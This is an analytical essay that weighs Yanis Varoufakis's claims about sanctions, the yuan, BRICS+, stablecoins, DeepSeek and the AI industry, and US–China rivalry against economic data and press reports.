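### The freeze of Russia's reserves

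Varoufakis compares Chinese cloud finance and the digital yuan before 2022 to a new road with little traffic. Four days after Russia invaded Ukraine, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. Varoufakis asks readers to imagine themselves as China's finance minister, with trillions in American assets. He writes that everyone had known Washington could seize such money, but nobody had believed it would, because foreigners would then never trust it with their savings again.

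In the book, he says that the Federal Reserve froze the money and Washington seized it. He put it more strongly in a 2023 interview, *Wie der US Dollar die Welt kontrolliert*, saying that the Federal Reserve had confiscated "350 billion Russian dollars". He mentions the role of European authorities only in the *Taipei Times* column.

Most of the money, about €210 billion, was in the EU. Nearly all of that was at Euroclear, a Brussels company that holds securities for banks and governments. Only about $5 billion was in the United States. Russia had been moving out of dollars for years because it feared American sanctions, and at the start of 2022 it had about 34 per cent of its reserves in euros and 11 per cent in dollars. Russia still owns the frozen assets, though the EU has used the income from them to help Ukraine. In December 2025, EU governments extended the freeze indefinitely but could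 not agree to borrow against the assets.

Russia had already tried to move away from the dollar, but holding euros did not protect it from the freeze. Tricontinental (2024), a left-wing research institute, argued that the freeze had damaged trust in both currencies and alarmed China. This argument makes the yuan more attractive than Varoufakis's version does to a government that expects a quarrel with the whole West. But China can't protect its own reserves by moving them into yuan, because a country can't hold its foreign reserves in its own currency. Nearly all the markets big enough for China's savings belong to countries that joined the freeze.

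Central banks sought safety in gold, buying more than 1,000 tonnes a year from 2022 to 2024, about twice their annual average over the previous decade. China's recorded holdings of US government bonds fell from around $1 trillion in early 2022 to about $700 billion in late 2025, though it may hold some through accounts in other countries.

### How much has moved to the yuan?

The yuan's share of central banks' foreign-currency reserves fell from almost 3 per cent in early 2022 to just under 2 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, according to the International Monetary Fund (IMF), while the dollar's share was about 57 per cent. The yuan's share of the value of payments that banks send over SWIFT rose from 2.2 per cent in February 2022 to 4.7 per cent in July 2024, then fell to around 3 per cent in late 2025. The economist Danny Quah wrote in 2026 that the dollar's share of both payments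 and reserves remained "stubbornly high".

SWIFT's figures exclude payments whose instructions are sent through CIPS's own messaging service, and CIPS has grown quickly. It handled about 80 trillion yuan in 2021 and 175 trillion, or some $24 trillion, in 2024. CHIPS, the private American system, handles that much in less than three weeks. A good deal of the CIPS total also comes from financial investment, much of it through Hong Kong, so the total is weak evidence of whether exporters like Jürgen are changing their habits. But China's trade has shifted towards the yuan. By 2025 China was settling nearly 30 per cent of its goods trade in yuan, and almost all its trade with Russia was in yuan and roubles.

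The digital yuan has done much less abroad. It is used there mainly through mBridge, a shared network on which banks in China, Hong Kong, Thailand, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia can exchange their central banks' digital money directly. The BIS helped to build mBridge and withdrew in October 2024. By November 2025, the network had carried 4,047 payments worth 387 billion yuan, less than CIPS handles on an average working day. About 95 per cent of that value was in digital yuan.

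Varoufakis was right that sanctions would push trade towards the yuan, at least for Russia, but he was wrong to describe the payments system as "run by Chinese cloud capital". The payments have mostly gone through CIPS, which links ordinary banks under the central bank's supervision and has little to do with WeChat or Alipay.

### A payment route without a reserve currency

The main objection to a yuan system is that foreigners can't easily obtain yuan or find a good use for them. Michael Pettis, the economist whom Varoufakis quotes on the burden of the dollar, has made this objection for years. China sold about $1.2 trillion more in goods than it bought in 2025, so the rest of the world as a whole can't build up yuan by trading with it. Beijing could let foreigners buy as many Chinese bonds and shares as they liked, but it restricts money crossing the border in both directions, partly because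 Chinese savers might otherwise send theirs abroad. Jürgen would face these restrictions with his spare 2.2 million yuan.

In *Revisiting the Bancor*, Powell rejects a related argument, that the BRICS countries' financial markets are too shallow to replace America's. (BRICS began as Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, and has since admitted several other countries.) He thinks America's markets are deep because it has paid for its trade deficits by creating dollars. If he is right, Pettis's case is stronger, since China has no such deficits.

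Varoufakis's argument doesn't depend on the yuan replacing the dollar. In *China's real plan for the dollar* (2025), a podcast with Munchau, he disputed the common belief that Beijing wants this and asked instead how China would get round American sanctions. A Chinese firm that sells machine parts to Iran needs a way to be paid, whatever currencies other countries hold in reserve. Quah similarly suggests that the currency may be a distraction and that the "pipes" through which value flows matter more.

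In December 2023, Biden threatened sanctions against foreign banks that helped Russia's arms industry. Chinese banks then delayed or refused many payments from Russia in 2024, including payments in yuan. CIPS was working normally, but the banks that used it had dollar business to lose. Russian importers had to turn to small regional banks and intermediaries, at a higher cost. A separate payment system protects a country only if enough of the banks using it can do without access to the dollar.

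### BRICS+ as a new Bretton Woods

Varoufakis proposed a more ambitious plan in *A Chinese New Bretton Woods* (2025), in which China would found a new monetary system without America or the EU, starting with the enlarged BRICS group, or BRICS+. The original system, named after the 1944 conference at Bretton Woods, tied other currencies to the dollar.

Varoufakis explains in an article for the Southern African Times why a payment network such as the proposed BRICS Pay would not be enough. Russia sells oil to India for rupees and then can't find enough to spend them on. He wants China to exchange these rupees for yuan at a nearly fixed rate, so that Russia can buy Chinese goods. Suppose Russia exchanges 100 billion rupees for eight billion yuan and spends the yuan on trucks. The truck maker is paid, and China's central bank is left with the rupees. If the rupee then falls by a tenth against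 the yuan, the bank loses 800 million yuan.

America supplied the world with dollars in the 1950s and 1960s despite its trade surplus, which partly answers Pettis. China could do something similar with yuan, but it would be lending to countries whose currencies it might not want.

The 2025 proposal also draws on John Maynard Keynes's plan for an international clearing union with its own unit of account, the bancor. Keynes would have charged countries for running large surpluses as well as large deficits, and America, then the main surplus country, refused. China is the main surplus country today, and it would have to either accept a penalty on its exports under Keynes's rules or finance its customers as America did. Not everyone sympathetic to BRICS thinks it needs such a currency, as the title of Hudson and Tyson's *BRICS Doesn’t Need a New Bancor* (2026) shows.

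Varoufakis does not expect China to launch a rival to the dollar system soon. In an article carried by the Brazilian institute IHU (2025), he compares the West to Oedipus's father, who brought about his own death by trying to escape a prophecy. He argues that China only wants to sell its goods, but that Western pressure may drive it to build a yuan-based Bretton Woods. In September 2026, in Diesen's interview *L'UE est finie et la Chine peut désormais déconnecter l'économie américaine* (2026), he argued that American hegemony will end when Beijing decides to turn BRICS+ into such a system, but that the Chinese are in no hurry and are building the infrastructure first. The forecast is hard to test because both continued delay and action would fit it.

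The BRICS governments are attempting less. Just before their New Delhi summit that month, Berliner Zeitung's *БРИКС ослабит доминирование доллара. И даже не с помощью новой валюты* (2026) reported that they meant to weaken the dollar's dominance without creating a common currency for now. Desde Abajo's *La Declaración de Nueva Delhi y el mito del multilateralismo progresista* (2026) argues that the BRICS bank, which was supposed to be a way out of the Bretton Woods system, has copied one of that system's institutions. In *Presidencia china del BRICS puede impulsar mayor autonomía económica y tecnológica* (Quenallata Paredes, 2026), a former Bolivian foreign minister says China should use its turn as BRICS chair in 2027 to promote trade in local currencies and alternative payment systems.

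### Dollar stablecoins

Since 2025 Varoufakis has also written about stablecoins as a way America might extend the dollar's reach. These are privately issued digital tokens that the issuer promises to exchange for a fixed sum, usually one dollar. The Genius Act, which Trump signed in July 2025, gave them a legal framework in the United States. Tether, the largest, had $174 billion in circulation by October 2025, according to *A Nobel laureate on why stablecoins may be nothing of the sort* (Tirole, 2025).

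Suppose a shopkeeper in Buenos Aires buys 1,000 tokens for $1,000. The issuer lends the money to the US government at 4 per cent, collects $40 a year and pays the shopkeeper nothing. In *Trump Wants Big Tech to Own the Dollar* (2025), Varoufakis calls this the privatisation of money and imagines Elon Musk's X issuing a coin. An American platform would then have the combination of payments and social media that he admires in WeChat. He also writes, incorrectly, that the Act bans digital currencies issued by central banks. In January 2025, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop work on one.

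In the same column, Varoufakis foresees a clash between public money, issued in China, India and perhaps the euro area, and private dollar tokens. This differs considerably from the book, in which platform owners drove the US–China rivalry on both sides. Events in China support the newer view. In October 2025, Ant and JD.com suspended plans to issue stablecoins in Hong Kong after mainland regulators objected.

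He expects the American stablecoin experiment to end badly. If holders rushed to redeem their tokens, the issuers would have to sell government bonds quickly, and in a column reprinted by The Asset he describes a "doom loop" running through stablecoins, shares and the $29 trillion bond market. *How America’s Stablecoin Gamble Could Backfire—and Hand China the Advantage* (Grigera Naón, 2025) reports his warning of a crisis worse than 2008. During a run in March 2023, Circle's coin, USDC, briefly fell below 90 cents because $3.3 billion of its reserves were in a failed bank. But Tether's $174 billion is about 0.6 per cent of the bond market he describes, so stablecoins would have to grow many times over to cause a crisis on the scale he warns of. The Jordan Times' *Who’s afraid of Stablecoins?* goes further and calls European alarm about them "unwarranted".

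### Must poorer countries choose a bloc?

Varoufakis predicted in 2023 that debt would force poorer countries to choose between a dollar-based fief and a yuan-based one. Their wealthy would no longer be able to sell grain in Shanghai and buy property in California. They would have to commit their future earnings from raw materials to one side.

So far, many governments have borrowed in both dollars and yuan. Argentina used yuan from a Chinese swap line to repay part of its IMF debt in 2023. It renewed that line in April 2025 and obtained a $20 billion line from the US Treasury six months later. Kenya converted its Chinese railway loans from dollars to yuan in October 2025, saving about $215 million a year in interest, and sold $1.5 billion of dollar bonds the same month. The United Arab Emirates belongs to mBridge and keeps its currency pegged to the dollar. India, which Varoufakis lists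 among the countries under pressure, belongs to BRICS, but its foreign minister said in December 2024 that India had never favoured abandoning the dollar.

Borrowers gain from having two lenders, and they will probably keep both as long as Washington and Beijing allow it. Trump has tried to discourage this by threatening BRICS members with 100 per cent tariffs if they create a currency to rival the dollar.

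Stablecoins present developing countries with what Varoufakis calls "a brutal choice". They can ban stablecoins and lose access to the money that flows through crypto markets, issue their own, or watch their citizens start using dollars on their phones. Brazil competes in another way, at least for domestic payments. In 2020 its central bank launched Pix, an instant payment system in Brazil's own currency that is free for individuals, and most Brazilian adults now use it.

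## DeepSeek, Chinese industrial AI and the risk of conflict

Before 2025, Varoufakis wrote about China's challenge to Silicon Valley mainly in terms of platforms and payments. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek, a small company in Hangzhou, challenged Silicon Valley with R1, an AI model that anyone could download for free. R1 did about as well in mathematics and programming as o1, then the leading model from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. A week later, Nvidia lost about $590 billion of its market value in one day, as investors wondered whether AI companies would need so many of its chips.

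Varoufakis responded within days in *Cloud Capital vs AI* (2025), an article for DiEM25, the European political movement he co-founded. He argued that DeepSeek would ruin the business of selling AI but leave the owners of cloud capital unharmed.

### ChatGPT and Alexa

In the article, a ChatGPT subscription is an ordinary commodity. The customer pays a monthly fee for answers and can cancel when another company offers equally good ones for less or nothing. Alexa's answers are already free, and Amazon collects its cut when the customer buys something, so a free rival can't undercut it.

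Varoufakis drew several predictions from this:

- OpenAI would be badly damaged, along with any company that had invested heavily in selling AI as a service.
- Amazon would be untouched.
- Nvidia and other hardware makers would be safe in the long run, according to a note under the article, while companies that sell software faced "Armageddon".
- Washington would be alarmed, as it was in 1957 when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite.

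Some of his supporting history is wrong. He dates a leaked Google memo about the threat from cheap open models to 2017, but it was written in 2023, after ChatGPT's launch. He also writes that the code behind AI had always been open. Google published the basic design of today's language models in 2017, but OpenAI kept the weights of its main models secret. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and producing them is the expensive part. DeepSeek released its weights and put the computing cost of the final training run for R1's base model at only $5.6 million, which excludes staff and earlier experiments.

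### Who lost after DeepSeek?

OpenAI has lost a lot of money since then, but it has also grown quickly. Its revenue was $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, as Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, almost three times as much as a year earlier. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reported 1.2 billion weekly users, while ChatGPT had about 300 million when DeepSeek appeared. OpenAI's operating loss for the quarter was $13.5 billion, according to Landymore (2026) in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. The company prefers a figure of $10.9 billion, which leaves out the cost of shares given to employees.

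In 2026 Varoufakis added that the costs of language models rise exponentially while subscription revenue rises more or less in a straight line. At OpenAI, however, revenue grew faster than costs over the summer of 2026. Landymore (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* that revenue rose by about half between the second and third quarters, while the adjusted loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. These figures imply that costs rose by about a quarter, from roughly $16.8 billion to $20.9 billion. The autumn figures fit Varoufakis's argument better. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that annualised revenue had been stuck at about $50 billion for two months, a fifth below the company's target, and that cash losses were expected to reach $45 billion for the year. OpenAI still had $130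 billion on its balance sheet, so it is in no immediate danger.

Varoufakis was right that competition would make AI cheaper. The research group Epoch AI (2026) estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of a given level of performance falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 per cent on a difficult science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents. If OpenAI had kept selling the same quality and cut its prices 13-fold in a year, it would have needed to sell 39 times as much to triple its revenue. In practice, customers moved to better models and gave them longer jobs, which kept spending up. Storm (2026), in *Russell’s Teapot*, nevertheless counts a growing price war among the signs of an AI bubble, along with lenders' heavy exposure to software firms, which is the nearest thing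 so far to the predicted Armageddon in software.

Free Chinese models have added to the competition. According to Verso's *The Varieties of Algorithmic Capitalism*, DeepSeek and Kimi K3, a model the Beijing company Moonshot released in July 2026, reshuffled a field American companies had dominated. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are now Chinese, though they remain some months behind the best American models.

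OpenAI's most damaging rivals, however, are American companies that keep their best models closed. Anthropic earned about $17 billion in the third quarter, 1.7 times as much as OpenAI, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu in *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026). It makes its money by selling access to its models, mostly to businesses, so under Varoufakis's theory it belongs to the doomed half of the industry. It went public in November at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, and in early December its shares were 45 per cent above the offering price. A high share price can be part of a bubble, but Anthropic's sales are hard to reconcile with the idea that a free alternative had already destroyed the market for paid AI.

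Amazon did well, as Varoufakis expected. Its advertising revenue, much of it paid by sellers for better placement on its site, rose from about $56 billion in 2024 to more than $68 billion in 2025. Nvidia recovered within months and in October 2025 became the first company worth $5 trillion. Its shares fell 8 per cent on 4 December 2026, after a Senate hearing on the Huang scandal and news of OpenAI's weak sales, neither of which shows that investors were right to sell because of DeepSeek.

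Washington was alarmed too, but it did not respond as it had to Sputnik. Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" on the day of the crash. The government then restricted exports of the H20 chip, allowed them again and later approved exports of a much better chip.

### Assistants that shop

ChatGPT had a free version from the start. In December 2026 about 100 million people paid for ChatGPT, roughly one in twelve of OpenAI's weekly users. The rest used it for free, as Alexa's customers do. OpenAI began showing advertisements to some of these free users in February 2026, and by December the advertisements were bringing in revenue at an annual rate of $3 billion, about 6 per cent of the company's total.

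Amazon took Alexa in the other direction a month after the DeepSeek article, when it announced Alexa+, an AI version costing $19.99 a month for people outside its Prime membership scheme. The original Alexa was also a poor example of a product that extracts rent. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that the Amazon division that makes Alexa speakers had lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021. Customers mostly asked Alexa for music, timers and the weather.

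OpenAI's Dots are even harder to classify. These assistants can browse the web, send email and buy things through a customer's accounts, and subscribers who pay $20 a month have had them since 2 December, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). Suppose a subscriber asks for a kettle. If OpenAI's only income is the $20, it has no reason to prefer one seller to another. If sellers also pay it 5 per cent of each sale, it earns $5 on a $100 kettle and has a reason to steer the buyer towards those sellers. The software would then be both a commodity and cloud capital. OpenAI has already tried charging sellers. In September 2025 it let Americans buy from Etsy shops inside ChatGPT and took a fee from the shops, but by March 2026 it was leaving checkout to the sellers.

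Such an assistant could also weaken Amazon. The kettle maker that keeps $60 from a $100 sale on Amazon could sell the kettle for $80 on its own site, and both maker and buyer would gain. People seldom look for such offers, but software can check a hundred shops in a minute. Amazon seems to take the danger seriously. In November 2025 it sued the AI company Perplexity to stop Perplexity's assistant from shopping on Amazon for customers.

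Varoufakis has changed his argument to account for this. In *Can we escape AI slavery?* (February 2026), he compares AI to Janus, the Roman god with two faces. One face is the sale of subscriptions, which he describes as a bubble. The other is the collection of cloud rent, which he argues AI companies turned to after DeepSeek. In 2025 he treated commodity and cloud capital as two kinds of product, but now he treats them as two ways to make money from the same machines. But *The Marxist Case for the Technofeudal Hypothesis* (August 2026) still defines cloud capital as a network of machines that "produce no commodities".

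The newer version of Varoufakis's argument describes companies such as OpenAI better, but it is harder to prove wrong because it would fit either OpenAI's failure, as a bubble bursting, or its survival on advertising, as a move into the technofeudal sector. His testable claim is that people will become so dependent on an assistant that giving it up will feel like a divorce. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model in August 2025, enough users were distressed that the company restored it within days. Programmers are less attached to particular models, and one early tester of GPT-6.2 publicly recommended Anthropic's model for coding instead.

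His main example of the second face is Instacart, an American grocery delivery company that he describes as charging each customer the most that person will pay. A study by Consumer Reports and its partners found in December 2025 that shoppers saw prices up to 23 per cent apart for the same item. But Instacart said it had assigned the prices at random, without using personal data. It ended the price tests that month, before his essay appeared.

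### Robots in China, agents in America

Varoufakis applied the same division to the two countries in September 2026. In *China's AI boom is reviving Marxist economics*, a Project Syndicate column that the Australian site Pearls and Irritations also carried, he reports the views of a minority of Chinese economists who still take Marx seriously, but does not name them. The biography under the column lists him as a senior research fellow at Fudan University in Shanghai, which helps to explain his access to Chinese economists but also ties him to a state university.

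These economists had feared a "rent trap", in which competition cuts industrial profits and the wealthy buy property and shares instead. Asset prices then rise and factories close. According to the column, China has 170 trillion yuan (about $25 trillion) of savings from its trade surplus that could also go into property and shares. That figure is far more than China has ever earned from trade surpluses, but it is close to the total of Chinese households' bank deposits.

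The economists believe AI offers a way out, based on Marx's theory that only human labour creates value and a machine merely passes on the labour that went into building it. Suppose a robot takes 100 hours of labour to build and makes 1,000 kettles in its lifetime. It adds a tenth of an hour to each kettle. If robots also build the robots and mine the metal, the labour in a kettle shrinks towards nothing, and so does its value. Goods become abundant, there is less wealth to push up asset prices, and China no longer needs to export to keep its economy in balance. The economists think China can automate fully because its state can tolerate falling profits. American technology companies, in their view, rent out AI agents to offices and extract the value that the rest of the economy still produces.

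Varoufakis sets this out with evident sympathy but does not endorse it. He asks whether the Chinese state would use the new abundance to let people flourish, or whether an elite would use AI to enrich itself as Big Tech does. An earlier problem is that whoever owned the copper mines, the land and the power stations could still charge for them, however little labour it took to make a kettle. Chinese factories already produce more than the country buys, which has so far led to falling factory prices and a record trade surplus.

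The contrast between the two countries holds for robots. China installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than half the world's total, while the United States installed about 34,000, according to the International Federation of Robotics. But these figures include programmable arms that weld the same joint all day, so they are better evidence of the size of Chinese manufacturing than of AI.

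The contrast is much weaker in services. By the official count, more than 500 million people in China were using generative AI by the middle of 2025. Alibaba has connected its Qwen assistant to its shopping and payment apps, so people can order food through it. In December 2025 ByteDance put an assistant on a phone that could operate other companies' apps, and the owners of WeChat and Alipay restricted it, much as Amazon tried to restrict Perplexity's assistant. They were protecting their cloud fiefs, which doesn't fit the column's picture of a China busy with factories. Some Chinese models are also closed, including some of Alibaba's best. And American companies automate physical work too. Amazon had a million robots in its warehouses by mid-2025.

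Varoufakis is more careful in another column from that month, published in Czech as *Umělá inteligence a iluze produktivity* (2026). He says only that AI combined with robotics may raise China's output and, at least in the short run, its net returns. In the West, he expects AI to greatly increase the number of tasks completed per worker but reduce the money produced per worker, because platforms will take the profits and wages will fall.

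### From cloud capital to war

Varoufakis argued in another column in February 2025 that cloud capital was making a real war more likely, two years after he had described the New Cold War as a clash of class interests. He began with the "Thucydides Trap", the political scientist Graham Allison's name for the danger when a rising power confronts a dominant one, and gave four ways cloud capital makes it worse. One is China's rival payment system, which he ranked well above DeepSeek as a source of American hostility. The other three concern weapons, public debate and Europe.

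He argues that AI makes killing cheaper and easier to order. A swarm of small drones that recognise faces costs far less than a bomber, and leaders may find it easier to approve. In Ukraine, cheap drones have destroyed expensive tanks, although people still pilot most of the drones. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that Israel's army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds checking a name. The army disputed this account. Both cases concern how armies fight once a war has begun, and neither shows that cheaper weapons led a government to start one.

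Varoufakis's evidence is that Palantir, which sells data software to armies, had become worth more than the arms maker Lockheed Martin. That valuation reflects what investors expected, whereas Palantir's revenue in 2024 was about $3 billion and Lockheed's about $71 billion. It is also unclear why a drone or a software contract counts as cloud capital, which by his definition changes people's behaviour and lets its owner charge for access.

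The argument about public debate starts from better evidence. Social media companies earn more when people stay longer, and Varoufakis says anger keeps them there. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli et al., 2025) found that Twitter's ranking system showed people more hostile political posts than a simple newest-first feed did. Whether this changes what people believe is less certain. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess et al., 2023) found no significant change in political polarisation among thousands of Facebook and Instagram users who were given a newest-first feed for three months. Varoufakis's argument also depends on anger weakening democratic institutions and on weaker institutions letting leaders go to war, but he offers no evidence for either step.

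Europe lacks cloud capital. Synergy Research Group estimated in 2025 that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about 70 per cent of the European cloud market and European companies about 15. The introduction to Green European Journal's *Freeing Europe from Cloud Giants* (2026), in which the economist Cecilia Rikap discusses the same three companies, says that EU attempts to rein in Big Tech through regulation have fallen short. Varoufakis concludes that Europe has become too weak to restrain the two powers as it did in the Cold War. But a shortage of cloud capital can't fully explain Europe's weakness, because the Dutch government followed Washington on exports to China even though ASML's monopoly on the most advanced chipmaking machines gives the Netherlands a stronger position than Europe holds in any cloud service.

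The column also opens with German bunkers and Swedish advice on surviving a war. Both are preparations against Russia, which by Varoufakis's own account has little cloud capital, and which invaded Ukraine for reasons his four routes do not cover.

### Could agreements on AI ease the rivalry?

Varoufakis tends to focus on who owns AI more than on the technology itself. *Ya yapay zeka kontrolden çıkarsa?* (Avjîn, 2026) describes a September 2026 broadcast in which he argued that the main danger of AI is the power it gives to the companies and states that control it. When an AI agent does harm, he wants to know why its makers gave it permission to act. He also doubts that safety is the only reason AI companies ask governments to regulate them.

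Varoufakis does not say so himself, but one can infer from his theory that an agreement on AI safety would not remove the cause of the US–China conflict. If cloud rents drive the conflict, a promise to keep humans in charge of weapons would not change who collects the income from TikTok or who runs the world's payments. If each government mainly fears that the other will gain a military or technological lead through AI, an agreement could reduce that fear, provided each side can check that the other is keeping it. An agreement can be worth having in either case, as in 1972, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missiles although they remained enemies.

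After a summit in September 2026, Axios reported that Washington had announced a regular dialogue with Beijing on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", and according to the Chinese account, AI should stay under human control. Washington tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies the same month.

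The United States and China are also quarrelling over distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. A developer might send half a million programming problems to an American model and use the replies to train its own. In September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an industrial scale. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) quoted an American official who called distillation the main reason that Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials had reportedly defended it in July as a standard technique.

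The dispute over distillation partly fits both explanations of the conflict, because distillation can reduce American companies' sales and narrow their country's lead. But it fits Varoufakis's version badly, because copying a model's answers threatens the business of selling AI without giving a Chinese company Amazon's sellers or Facebook's users. Varoufakis had written off that business in January 2025, yet the US government is using its security agencies to defend it.

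If fear is the cause, an agreement on military AI would matter most. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), no written statement released after the talks included that commitment.
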